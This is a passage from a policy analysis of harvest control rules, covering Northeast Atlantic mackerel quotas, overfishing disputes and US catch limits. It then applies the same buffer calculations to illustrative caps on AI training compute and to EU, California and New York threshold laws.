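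Governments could also use the clause to avoid unpopular cuts by calling the circumstances exceptional. Managers can limit this by defining the triggers beforehand and letting scientists decide whether they have been met. Regular reviews reduce the need for the clause. Punt and colleagues give planned review intervals of four years in South Africa, usually five at the IWC, and nine for southern bluefin tuna.

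### The mackerel evaluation

In 2020, ICES delivered a mackerel evaluation at the request of Norway, the EU and the Faroes, but it did not lead to a strategy that all parties accepted. After the 2025 benchmark, PelAC (2025) called for a new evaluation.

Two requests followed, one for a full MSE of long-term strategies and the other the June 2026 request for rules with a minimum fishing rate. The June request came from the UK, Norway, Iceland, Greenland and the Faroes, which wanted something sooner in case the stock was again below Blim. They asked ICES for a shortcut MSE, based on an approach from an ICES workshop on rebuilding plans, and planned to use the results only until the full MSE was ready.

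The shortcut simulation would test minimum values of F from 0 to 0.1 in steps of 0.025, assuming that the recent low recruitment would continue and leaving out change limits. Analysts would report how many years the stock took to rise above Blim and the trigger, and its chance of being above each one in a given year. They would run the simulation from the 2025 assessment, then repeat it from the 2026 one to see whether a routine update changed the results.

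The request includes two versions of the rule. In the first, F follows the usual ICES slope until the stock falls to Blim, then drops to the minimum. In the second, which analysts would test if time allowed, F falls in a straight line towards zero at Blim but never goes below the minimum. The two versions differ most just above Blim, where the stock is now. With the 2025 reference points and an SSB of 3.2 million tonnes, the usual slope gives an F of 0.148 and the steeper line gives 0.024. The second figure is lower than all the nonzero minimum rates, so any of them would set the catch instead.

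ICES scheduled the results for 30 September 2026, alongside the 2027 advice, and planned to list only the options that proved precautionary. The results could not change the headline advice, because some of the stock's managers, including the EU, had not joined the request, so the headline advice is not evidence that a minimum fishing rate is safe. The 2025 forecasts give some idea of the short-term risk. By interpolation, an F of 0.1 in 2026 would have left about a 54% chance of the stock being below Blim a year later, compared with 50% under that year's advice. The simulations were meant to test whether this small one-year difference adds up over ten years.

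The requesting governments supplied the experts who would run the simulations, with ICES groups reviewing the work. That saves time, but it means the governments that want a minimum catch also provide the people who test it, so the review matters more.

Ian Gatt, who chairs the Scottish Pelagic Sustainability Group, told Strong that the stock's improvement vindicates the states that set the 2026 TAC above the advice. But ICES had estimated a 43% chance that this TAC would leave the stock above Blim in 2027, so a good result would not have been surprising even if the decision was too risky. One real outcome is weak evidence about the risk of a decision, which is why managers simulate thousands.

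### Objections and replies

MSE is slow and expensive. The whaling procedure and the bowhead rule each took eight years, and analysts testing the Pacific sardine rule took several shortcuts because managers needed an answer. An agency can save time and money by testing one generic rule on many kinds of stock, as ICES did for its data-limited rules, but a generic rule usually performs worse than one designed for a particular stock. Punt and colleagues accept that a badly conducted MSE can be less useful than an ordinary assessment with case-by-case advice.

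A more serious danger is false confidence when the real stock is unlike any of those simulated. Sarah Kraak and colleagues argued in 2011 that analysts often choose the uncertainties arbitrarily and can miss the ones that matter. In an early attempt to design a procedure for southern bluefin tuna, for example, analysts did not at first consider that past catches had been far larger than reported. Punt and colleagues reply that leaving out a key uncertainty is a fault in the particular study, and that using a standard list of factors makes such omissions less likely. They also concede that nobody can identify every important uncertainty in advance, and that the old hope of letting a rule run for many years without intervention was probably mistaken.

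The Pacific sardine rule shows how a tested rule can go out of date. From 1998 to 2012 it was:

catch = (biomass − 150,000) × fraction × 0.87

The catch could not exceed 200,000 tonnes. The 0.87 was the share of the stock in US waters, and the fraction varied from 5% to 15% with the sea temperature at a pier in California. For a biomass of a million tonnes, the catch could therefore be anywhere from about 37,000 to 111,000 tonnes. The simulations behind the rule had assumed a link between temperature and the stock's productivity. In 2013 scientists found that temperatures at the pier no longer followed the trend in most other records off the coast, and managers revised the rule in 2014 after a new management strategy evaluation (MSE).

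Critics also object that managers can choose the tuning that gives them the catch they want. Norway gets larger quotas by tuning its version of the whaling algorithm to leave 60% of the unfished population after 100 years in a standard trial, instead of the IWC's 72%. Punt and colleagues answer that managers should choose the balance between catch and risk, because that is a policy choice, and scientists should decide which operating models are plausible. Publishing the tuning target at least lets everyone see what risk the managers have accepted. Managers can also set minimum standards before they see any results and reject every rule that fails them, but they need standards that a simulation can measure. Whether a rule met a 0.1% limit on the yearly risk of collapse would depend on about ten runs in 10,000, and on the least certain assumptions in the models.

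## Getting the limit adopted and obeyed

The simulated fleet in the earlier example exceeded its catch limit by 10%. Real mackerel catches have exceeded the scientific advice by an average of 39% since 2010. The table uses the yearly figures that ICES published with its 2025 advice, and gives the upper end where ICES advised a range.

| Year | Advised catch (thousand t) | Sum of declared quotas (thousand t) | Catch (thousand t) | Catch above advice |
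|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 572 | 885 | 877 | 53% |
| 2011 | 672 | 959 | 950 | 41% |
| 2012 | 639 | 927 | 900 | 41% |
| 2013 | 542 | 906 | 937 | 73% |
| 2014 | 1,011 | 1,392 | 1,402 | 39% |
| 2015 | 906 | 1,229 | 1,216 | 34% |
| 2016 | 774 | 1,057 | 1,100 | 42% |
| 2017 | 857 | 1,173 | 1,161 | 35% |
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 1,024 | 86% |
| 2019 | 770 | 864 | 838 | 9% |
| 2020 | 922 | 1,091 | 1,032 | 12% |
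| 2021 | 852 | 1,199 | 1,083 | 27% |
| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 1,047 | 32% |
| 2023 | 782 | 1,188 | 1,057 | 35% |
| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 898 | 21% |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 755 (expected) | 31% |

From 2010 to 2024 the fleets caught about 15.5 million tonnes, 4.1 million more than ICES advised. But their governments had set quotas that were far too high, totaling 16.0 million tonnes, so most crews stayed within their limits, leaving aside any unrecorded catch.

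The overruns were smaller when there was an agreed total. Between 2000 and 2009, catches averaged 19% above the upper end of the advice.

Governments had some reason to distrust the advice. ICES first advised a catch of 318,403 tonnes for 2019, then raised it to 770,358 in the middle of that year after finding a problem with how the model used tagging data. The 2019 quotas were 2.7 times the original advice but only 12% above the revised advice. Following the original advice would have meant giving up a large catch because of a modelling error. Still, one correction in the fleets' favour does not justify exceeding the advice every year.

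### Shares that add up to more than the total

Six coastal states or blocs claim a share of the mackerel: the EU, the Faroe Islands, Greenland, Iceland, Norway and the United Kingdom. Russia also fishes the stock, mostly in international waters. They have never all agreed on how to divide the catch.

The dispute grew when mackerel spread north and west. Icelandic boats caught 363 tonnes in 2005 and 159,263 in 2011, and the Faroese catch rose from 14,062 tonnes in 2009 to 122,050 in 2011. The established mackerel-fishing nations did not reduce their quotas to make room. The European Commission and Norway condemned the newcomers' 2011 quotas as irresponsible, according to FiskerForum's *Action on mackerel stocks*.

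Partial deals followed. The European Commission's *Deal on Mackerel in the North-East Atlantic* (2014) announced a five-year arrangement between the EU, Norway and the Faroes that left room for another coastal state to join. The quotas declared for that year were still 38% above the upper end of the advice.

A state that cuts its quota alone bears the full loss of catch but gets only part of the benefit. The EU's fleet, for example, receives about a fifth of the total. Following the 2026 advice of 174,357 tonnes would give it roughly 35,000 tonnes, compared with 60,000 under the four states' figure of 299,010. By the ICES forecast, leaving those 25,000 tonnes in the sea would add about 20,000 tonnes, or 0.7%, to the spawning stock in 2027. The EU's boats would lose 42% of their catch for that gain, and other countries' boats could then catch most of the extra fish.

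Large quotas can also strengthen a state's claim in later negotiations, because governments cite past catches to justify their share. Europêche and EAPO, two EU fishing industry associations, make this complaint about the latest deal in *Four-party mackerel agreement sidelines EU, rewards overfishing and creates unlevel playing field* (2025). If they are right, a state that shows restraint during a dispute risks a smaller share when the dispute ends.

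### The 2026 mackerel decision

The EU tried to settle the total first. In November 2025 it proposed that the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), the treaty body for the region's international waters, set the 2026 limit at the advised level. The European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing* (2025) says most members opposed the proposal. A British government spokesperson told CMScoms that the coastal states had to agree on the total among themselves before NEAFC could act.

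On 15 December, the Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway and the United Kingdom signed their agreement on a TAC of 299,010 tonnes. The record published by the UK Government gives the four states 79.45% of the total between them:

| State | Share before transfers | Share after transfers | Quota (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 25.36% | 30.55% | 91,348 |
| Norway | 28.24% | 26.40% | 78,939 |
| Faroe Islands | 13.35% | 12.00% | 35,881 |
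| Iceland | 12.50% | 10.50% | 31,396 |

The transfers were partly payment for access to fishing grounds. A separate deal (Scottish Government, *Mackerel UK and Norway*) lets Norwegian boats catch 60% of Norway's share, or about 47,000 tonnes, in British waters.

The four states described their total of 299,010 tonnes as a catch consistent with maximum sustainable yield, and the Faroese government said that it followed the ICES FMSY principle, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction*. This is partly true. The figure comes from the ICES sloped rule, but it leaves out the extra cut for stocks below Blim.

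They also argued that a deal between four parties was better than none. The Scottish Government's *UK, Norway, Faroe Islands and Iceland reach mackerel arrangement* (2025) estimates that the coastal states would fish about 107.5% of the TAC under the agreement and almost 118% without it. Norway's fisheries minister, Marianne Sivertsen Næss, said the deal would reduce pressure on the stock over time and welcomed Iceland's participation (CMScoms' *European Commission warns of 'irreversible damage' as UK and Nordic allies sign* (2025)). Ian Gatt of the Scottish Pelagic Sustainability Group told Strong that the states had also considered social and economic effects.

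The claims overlapped less, but the total they applied to was higher. At 107.5% of the TAC, the coastal states would catch about 321,000 tonnes. Russia's quota of 67,548 tonnes brings the sum to 389,000, more than twice the advised catch. With that catch, the chance of the stock being below Blim in 2027 would be about 62%, interpolating between the ICES scenarios, compared with 57% for the TAC itself and 50% for the advised catch.

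The agreement runs through 2028 and includes a request for ICES to test a long-term strategy, including under scenarios in which catches always exceed the advice by 10%, 20% or 30%. These scenarios are more realistic than assuming that catches match the advice, but even a 30% overrun is smaller than the average overrun since 2010.

### The EU's objections and its change of course

The European Commission objected that the four states had not consulted the EU and that their TAC could irreversibly damage the stock (EU Reporter, *Commission concerned about mackerel arrangement between the UK, Norway, Iceland*). Europêche called the TAC a "huge gamble" in a statement on FiskerForum. French fishing organisations complained that their boats had to follow strict limits while competing with imports from countries that ignored the advice.

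At first the EU kept to the advice. It adopted provisional quotas for the first half of 2026 and set them at 90% of its share of the advised catch, because boats catch much of their mackerel early in the year. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2026/249* (2026) explains that the EU would set final quotas after further talks. Those talks, on 5 and 6 March, made no progress, according to the Commission's *Commission regrets lack of progress in coastal states consultations on mackerel* (2026).

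On 30 March the EU gave up its 70% cut and adopted the same 48% cut as the four states (Agence Europe's *EU limits reduction in mackerel fishing quotas in 2026 in North-East Atlantic* (2026)). It had kept the larger cut for about three and a half months. The change was bad for the stock but understandable, because the EU could not have protected the mackerel by itself.

### Pressure from retailers

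Shops and food companies have tried to influence governments through the market. The North Atlantic Pelagic Advocacy Group represents more than 50 retailers, suppliers and food service companies and wants an agreement on quota shares, as WeAreAquaculture's *Looming mackerel crisis in North East Atlantic* reports. The British supermarket chain Waitrose stopped selling its mackerel products after the 2025 advice.

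The mackerel fisheries had already lost their Marine Stewardship Council certification, which many retailers use to identify sustainable fish. The council's *Mackerel supplies under threat as new scientific advice recommends 77% cut* reports that some brands have switched to certified Chilean jack mackerel. Losing certification did not bring quotas into line with the scientific advice. Catches were 12% above the advice in 2020 and 27% to 35% above it in each of the next three years. The overruns might have been larger without this pressure, but it was too weak to end them.

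### Russia and the limits of trade measures

Russia was not part of the December agreement and set its own 2026 quota at 67,548 tonnes, equal to 22.6% of the four states' TAC. A Russian industry leader, Konstantin Drevetnyak, pointed out that this was 38% below the previous year's quota. But the other states were reducing their total by 48%, so Russia was claiming a larger share than the year before.

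In June 2026 the other NEAFC members adopted measures against Russian mackerel fishing. Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026) lists them:

- Russian boats may catch 1,495 tonnes in international waters, which is 0.5% of the four states' TAC.
- Vessels from other NEAFC members may not refuel Russian boats that exceed this limit or take fish from them at sea.
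- The EU, the UK and Iceland apply the restrictions in their own waters too, and bar Russian vessels carrying mackerel above the limit from their ports.

The measures took effect on 28 August despite Russia's objection (The Brussels Times, *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown*, 2026). They do not require Russia's cooperation, because they make fishing more expensive by denying its boats fuel, ports and places to transfer their catch. Russian vessels transfer fish at sea more than 100 times a year in the NEAFC area, so a ban on helping them could matter, though less if Russia used its own supply ships and ports. When ICES issued its advice a month later, it still expected a total 2026 catch of about 400,000 tonnes, which leaves little room for a large fall in Russia's catch.

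Critics see the measures as a way to take Russia's share. Jonny Hughes of the Blue Marine Foundation, a conservation charity, called them "a pretty obvious quota grab" in Inside Climate News' *Europe Opens a New Front in the Mackerel Wars*. He said Russia had historically caught 20% to 22% of the total. The Commission replied that the measures do not transfer any Russian quota to others. It justified them by citing a fivefold rise in Russia's claimed share since 2004.

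The catch records do not fully support either side. Russia took 7.5% of the catch in 2004 and between 8% and 15% in each year from 2014 to 2024. Its present claim is therefore well above its record, but it is about three times its actual share in 2004, not five times. Most of the excess catch since 2010 also came from the states that are now restricting Russia. The case against Russia also has a legal weakness, because NEAFC never adopted the TAC that its members use to measure Russia's quota, according to SeafoodSource's *North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission continues steps to address Russian mackerel fishing*.

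Trade measures may work better against a country that depends on the market it could lose. In August 2013 the EU banned imports of Faroese-caught mackerel and Atlanto-Scandian herring after the Faroe Islands set their own herring quota, more than tripling their share. It lifted the ban a year later, after the Faroes had accepted a smaller herring quota. Russia has other buyers and already faces wider EU sanctions, so the EU has less influence over it through the threat of lost sales.

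### Atlantic yellowfin tuna

Members of the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas have agreed on a total allowable catch (TAC) for yellowfin but not on how to divide it. Bylett (2026), in *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation*, reports that catches have exceeded the TAC for 12 years. The commission's scientific committee has repeatedly asked members to allocate the catch, but the members' meeting in November 2026 again ended without a deal. Europêche, whose members fish for yellowfin, said that nobody circulated a common negotiating text until the eve of the meeting's last day.

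Without national quotas, a country cannot tell how much its fleet must cut when the total catch is too high. The same commission divides Atlantic bluefin tuna into national quotas, and its members have so far accepted the limits that the bluefin formula produces. Bluefin had recovered by the time they adopted the formula, which made agreement easier. Members may soon have to negotiate over yellowfin under worse conditions, because scientists will reassess the stock in 2027 and could recommend a lower TAC.

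EU law gives each country a fixed percentage of most stocks, so ministers can argue about the total each year without renegotiating the shares. Fixed shares do not guarantee restraint, but in October 2026 ministers kept the limit for central Baltic herring below the scientific advice while raising it by 71%, according to The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict* (2026).

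### Binding limits in the United States

In US federal waters, councils may not set a catch limit above their scientists' recommendation. The law also requires accountability measures, which are steps to prevent or correct an overrun. A manager may close a fishery during the season when the catch approaches the limit. If the fleet still catches too much, the manager may shorten the next season or deduct the excess from the next limit. For a stock under a rebuilding plan, the guidelines normally call for deducting the full excess. If the catch exceeds the limit more than once in four years, the council should review the whole system.

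Suppose the limit is 10,000 tonnes and the fleet catches 11,500. If the regulator deducts the full excess, next year's limit is 8,500, so the two-year total is still 20,000 if the fleet then complies. The deduction does not replace the fish that the extra catch would have produced, but it removes most of the gain from exceeding the limit.

Courts can enforce these duties. In 2014 a federal court ruled that NOAA Fisheries had failed to prevent recreational fishers in the Gulf of Mexico from repeatedly exceeding their red snapper quota. The agency then set the recreational catch target 20% below the quota and cut the federal season to nine days. No court has comparable power over the mackerel states' joint total.

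Overfishing has become uncommon in federal waters but has not ended. NOAA's *Status of Stocks 2023* listed 21 stocks as subject to overfishing, about 6% of those with a known overfishing status. It listed 47 stocks, or 18% of those with a known biomass status, as overfished, meaning the population is too small, whatever the current fishing rate. Worldwide, the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's 2025 review classed 35.5% of stocks as overfished. That figure is not directly comparable with the 18%, because the UN agency uses a higher biomass threshold.

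The American system has gaps. Annual catch limits may not apply to stocks under international agreements, where the United States must bargain with other countries. A fleet can also obey a limit that is too high, as Wiedenmann and Jensen found for several New England groundfish stocks. A legal duty to follow the advice makes the quality of the estimate more important. Managers cannot choose a higher limit when the estimate is too low, and they usually have little reason to choose a lower one when it is too high.

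### Whether strict management rebuilds stocks

In *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (2020), Ray Hilborn and colleagues collected trends in biomass and fishing pressure for scientifically assessed stocks, which provide about half of the world's reported marine catch. They compared these trends with how intensively countries manage their fisheries, which they measured through expert surveys covering research, rules and enforcement.

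On average, the assessed stocks were growing and had reached the proposed target levels. Regions with less developed management had fishing rates about three times as high and stocks about half as large. We would expect this if management works, but countries with strong management also tend to be richer, can pay fishers to leave the industry, and can import fish while their own stocks recover. Agencies assess valuable stocks more often than minor ones, so the sample does not represent all fisheries.

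The biomass trends come from the same kind of assessments that Edgar and colleagues found too optimistic about depleted stocks, so some recent increases could be phantom recoveries. They are unlikely to explain the whole difference between regions, but they could make the recovery look larger than it was.

Michael Melnychuk and colleagues (2021) used a stronger design in *Identifying management actions that promote sustainable fisheries*. They compiled the management histories of 288 assessed fisheries and compared each stock before and after governments introduced particular measures, which removes many fixed differences between countries. Rebuilding plans had the largest effect on overfished stocks and quickly reduced fishing pressure. Harvest control rules and ratifying international fishing agreements also helped, and stocks did better as governments added more measures.

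Even this design cannot fully separate the effect of management from natural recovery. Governments usually adopt a rebuilding plan when a stock is very low, and some of those stocks would have grown anyway after a few good years of recruitment. Governments also tend to introduce several measures together, which makes it hard to credit any one of them. The drop in fishing pressure is better evidence of management's effect than the rise in biomass, because managers directly control fishing but not recruitment.

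Ratifying an agreement helps on average, but the benefit varies widely between fisheries. All the governments fishing Northeast Atlantic mackerel are bound by the UN Fish Stocks Agreement, which requires caution and cooperation, yet they have exceeded the scientific advice every year since the agreement took effect in 2001.

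## Working the steps through for a training cap

The computation thresholds in EU, California and New York law only trigger duties, and caps that would forbid a training run are still proposals. Both need revising as AI changes, but usually in opposite directions. The threshold for a duty meant only for the largest developers has to rise as everyone trains with more computation, whereas a cap has to fall as algorithms improve.

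### Thresholds that trigger duties

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*). According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks but may argue that its model is an exception. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

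The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions algorithmic improvements as a possible reason. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers the Act gives it. Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, then notifies the European Parliament and the Council. Either can block the delegated act within three months or extend that period by another three.

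The threshold was still 10²⁵ in July 2026, although many people wanted to change it. According to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025), France and Germany had pressed for a higher threshold to spare local firms. In October 2025, the Commission's research arm published studies that covered the question (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that tens of models were about to cross the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The Act sets no date for a revision, so the Commission can easily delay one.

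In the United States, a 2023 executive order used a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that the threshold was meant to rise over time so that it affected only a few systems. Bommasani and colleagues note that the government has since rescinded the order.

California's law, SB 53, also uses 10²⁶. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. According to a California Assembly analysis, these developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks but need not meet any particular standard.

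Unlike the EU, California has set dates for review. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists an annual report on the law's definitions, first due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider, including whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify that coverage. The department can only make recommendations, and the Legislature decides whether to act on them.

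New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same threshold of 10²⁶, according to the publisher IRMI. According to the text on the New York State Senate site, reporting will help the government notice dangerous capabilities as they emerge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. This is more flexible than California's system, but the general power to make rules doesn't require the department to revise the threshold.

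### Proposed caps

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four specify a level of computation above which training would be illegal: those by Aaron Scher and colleagues; Andrea Miotti and colleagues; Anthony Aguirre; and Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025).

| Proposal | Training forbidden above (FLOP) | Other control above (FLOP) |
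|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² (monitoring) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ (licence) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ (licence) |

Miotti would also limit processing speed to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and Aguirre to 10²⁰. A run would take about three years and two months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP at Miotti's limit, and about 116 days at Aguirre's. Miotti's speed limit would therefore stop most developers long before the cap did.

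Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise the cap regularly, using a broad set of capability tests. The panel would adjust the cap when a model reached a given score with less computation than the previous best. They also call for a "substantial safety margin" because such tests are imprecise, but they do not state a P*. Under their method, the panel would respond only after somebody had trained the more efficient model.

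Barnett builds on the agreement by Scher and colleagues and says governments must lower the cap if developers become able to train a dangerous model below it. The plan would also restrict research into more efficient training. Barnett thinks some restriction of this kind would be needed to restrain AI for more than a few months.

### The yearly cut

Suppose a legislature wants to keep effective compute below a level L of 10²⁵ FLOP, measured at the base year's efficiency. The regulator needs an estimate of algorithmic progress, and this example uses the range of 3 to 60 times a year that Barnett cites. The calculation treats this range as the 90% interval of a lognormal distribution, although it is not one, because its two ends measure different things. The results therefore illustrate the method and are not recommended caps.

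median = √(3 × 60) = 13.4

σ = ln(60 ÷ 3) ÷ (2 × 1.645) = 0.91

This σ is two and a half times the 0.36 that Ralston and colleagues found for Pacific fish stocks. The P* formula from the section on buffers then gives the number by which to divide the cap:

divisor = median × exp(−zσ)

A training cap is too loose when the regulator underestimates progress, so the minus sign makes the divisor larger when P* is below 0.5. For comparison, the last two columns use the median and 95% interval that Ho and colleagues estimated for pretraining. All the caps are for the first year, starting from 10²⁵ FLOP.

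| Accepted risk (P*) | Divisor, 3 to 60 | Cap (FLOP) | Divisor, 1.8 to 5.3 | Cap (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 13.4 | 7.5 × 10²³ | 2.8 | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 0.40 | 16.9 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 3.0 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 0.05 | 60 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4.4 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |

With the wide range, lowering P* from 0.50 to 0.40 reduces the cap by a fifth, and lowering it to 0.05 reduces it by more than three quarters. But the choice of range can matter even more, since the strictest cap from the narrow range is three times as high as the loosest cap from the wide one. So before debating P*, the legislature has to decide whether it wants to slow the leading developers or stop others from catching up.

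### Three years by hand

A regulator can test a rule on paper before running a full simulation. In this test, each cap lasts a year, and the regulator sets it so that effective compute should just reach L at the end of that year. Developers train exactly at the cap.

The first regulator divides the cap by 13.4 every year and never checks the result. If true progress is 60 times a year, the first cap of 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP allows 4.5 × 10²⁵ of effective compute by the end of the year, or 4.5 times L. The ratio of effective compute to L then grows by a factor of 4.5 each year.

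The second regulator measures progress at the end of each year but still has to guess the next year's progress. After the first year it knows that efficiency rose 60-fold, so it divides L by 60 × 13.4 and sets the next cap at 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. The measurement is a year old by the time that cap expires.

| End of year | Fixed divisor, true progress 60 | Yearly re-estimate, true progress 60 | Fixed divisor, true progress 3 | Yearly re-estimate, true progress 3 |
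|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 × L | 4.5 × L | 0.22 × L | 0.22 × L |
| 2 | 20 × L | 4.5 × L | 0.05 × L | 0.22 × L |
| 3 | 89 × L | 4.5 × L | 0.011 × L | 0.22 × L |

With the fixed divisor, effective compute ends at 89 times L or about a ninetieth of it. Re-estimating each year keeps the error to a factor of 4.5 in either direction, even though the measurement always comes a year late. It also stops the buffer from compounding. If true progress were 13.4, a regulator who divided by 60 every year without checking would leave developers with about a ninetieth of L after three years. One who re-estimated each year would leave them with between a fifth and a quarter of L.

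The second regulator could also use the measured rate. If it assumed that last year's rate would continue, and progress was a steady 60, effective compute would be exactly at L from the second year on. But if progress was 3 in the first year, 60 in the second and 3 in the third, the same rule would put effective compute at 20 times L in the second year and a twentieth of L in the third, whereas always assuming 13.4 would keep the error within a factor of 4.5. The regulator could compromise by assuming the geometric mean of last year's rate and 13.4. This would limit the error to a factor of 2.1 when progress is a steady 60, but let it reach 9.5 when progress alternates between 3 and 60. OpenAI's loss record changed slope abruptly in 2026, so a regulator should test its rule on both kinds of history.

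Shortening the delay helps in every case. If the regulator measured progress and reset the cap every quarter, the largest error with steady progress of 3-fold or 60-fold a year would be a factor of about 1.5 instead of 4.5. If it kept yearly caps and each took six months to approve, as an EU delegated act can, the error would rise to 9.5. These figures assume accurate measurements. If the regulator underestimated past gains by half, effective compute would be double what they imply.

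### Caps too low to enforce

If progress were 60-fold a year, the regulator that re-estimates would set its third cap at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Belfield puts training GPT-2, a 2019 model, at ten times that. Progress that fast may not last, but slower progress would also bring the cap down to levels that are hard to police.

If one of Nvidia's H100 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 10,000 chips about a month. Reaching the first-year cap at even odds, 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, takes 1,000 chips about three weeks. Reaching the cap at a P* of 0.05 takes 100 chips about seven weeks.

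Koopmanschap and Barten write that, seen from outside, a site with 10,000 chips has unusually large cooling equipment for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One program that looks for data centres in satellite images missed all four sites in its sample that were too small for 10,000 chips.

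A stricter buffer can therefore make a cap easier to break in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips from the factory would still work at lower caps, because few companies can make them. But it would miss chips that owners hid before tracking began, so regulators would need to register existing chips while the cap was still high enough for them to find large hidden sites.

### A draft rule

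The rule below resets the cap every quarter using this formula:

cap = L ÷ (E × D)

E is the measured gain in efficiency since the base year, and D is the progress expected before the next reset, with a buffer. The numbers are examples that the regulator would have to test by simulation.

| Clause | Draft text | Questions for scientists | Choices for the legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Every quarter, an independent office publishes its best estimate of E, without any hidden margin. | The value of E and its error | Whether E measures the leaders' progress or catch-up |
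| Buffer | The office sets D so that the chance of exceeding L is P*, normally 0.40. | The forecast of progress and its σ | P* and the capabilities that L is meant to prevent |
| Trigger | If outside tests find a model above L, P* falls in a straight line from 0.40 at L to 0.05 at twice L. | The effective compute that a test score implies | Where the line starts and ends |
| Change limit | The cap may fall by any amount but may rise by at most 10% a quarter. | How long a false alarm would keep the cap too low | The 10% |
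| Default | If there is no accepted estimate, the office assumes progress at the upper end of the last accepted interval, for at most six months. | The upper end, here 60 times a year | The use of the upper end, and the deadline |
| Exceptional circumstances | If data fall outside the range covered by the simulations, the office may tighten the cap at once and must call a review. | The simulated range, and whether the data fall outside it | Who may act, and for how long |

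At the start, E is 1. If progress is steady but its rate is unknown, the median for one quarter is 13.4^(1/4), or 1.91, and σ is 0.23. With a P* of 0.40, D is 2.03 and the first cap is 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is eight times the yearly cap at the same P*, because a yearly cap has to allow for a full year of progress from its first day. Developers would therefore have a reason to support quarterly measurement, even though it would mean more frequent cuts.

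The trigger checks the estimate of E against finished models. With a P* of 0.40, the office expects effective compute to exceed L fairly often, so one model slightly above L is not alarming. But forecast error alone would produce a model at twice L only about once in 2,000 quarters if progress is steady, or in about 4% of quarters if progress comes in independent quarterly jumps. In both cases, it is more likely that the estimate of E is wrong or that somebody has broken the cap. The sloped reduction in P* avoids the sudden jump in the limit that the mackerel strategy has at its trigger.

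The change limit applies only to increases, because effective compute could keep growing if the cap could fall by no more than 20% a year. If the office still had no estimate when the default expired after six months, the legislature would have to vote on a new cap. The exceptional circumstances clause should also apply if the cap falls below the level that inspectors can enforce, since a cap that low would restrict only the developers who chose to obey it.

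The rule must also specify which cap applies to a training run that lasts several months. The simplest choice is the cap in force when the run begins, so that developers know their limit in advance, as California's criteria recommend. Developers would have to register each run with its planned FLOP, and the registration should expire if training does not start within a few weeks. Otherwise developers could register dozens of runs to keep an old, higher cap.

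### Uncertainty about the ceiling

These calculations treat L as exact. If the legislature means L to be the point where models become dangerous, L is an estimate too. Barnett warns that it may be impossible to tell when AI reaches a point of no return. The highest of the four proposed caps is 1,000 times the lowest, though the caps may reflect different aims as well as different views of the danger.

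If the errors in L and in progress are independent, they combine like this:

combined σ = √(σ of progress² + σ of L²)

The next table shows the first yearly cap, with 10²⁵ still the best estimate of L. In the last row, the 90% interval for L is as wide as the spread of the four proposals.

| 90% interval for L | σ of L | Combined σ | Cap at P* = 0.40 (FLOP) | Cap at P* = 0.05 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
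| L known exactly | 0 | 0.91 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| Within a factor of 10 either way | 1.40 | 1.67 | 4.9 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²² |
| Within a factor of 32 either way | 2.10 | 2.29 | 4.2 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²² |

The cap is 7.5 × 10²³ in every row with a P* of 0.50, because uncertainty doesn't affect the cap at even odds. A very poor estimate of L lowers the cap by less than a third when P* is 0.40, but by a factor of ten when P* is 0.05.

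The regulator should calculate one buffer that covers both the error in L and the error in estimated progress. Suppose L is uncertain by a factor of 10 and the legislature divides it by 10 to be safe. If the regulator then applies its own buffer for progress at a P* of 0.05, the cap is 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, about a third of what the combined calculation gives.

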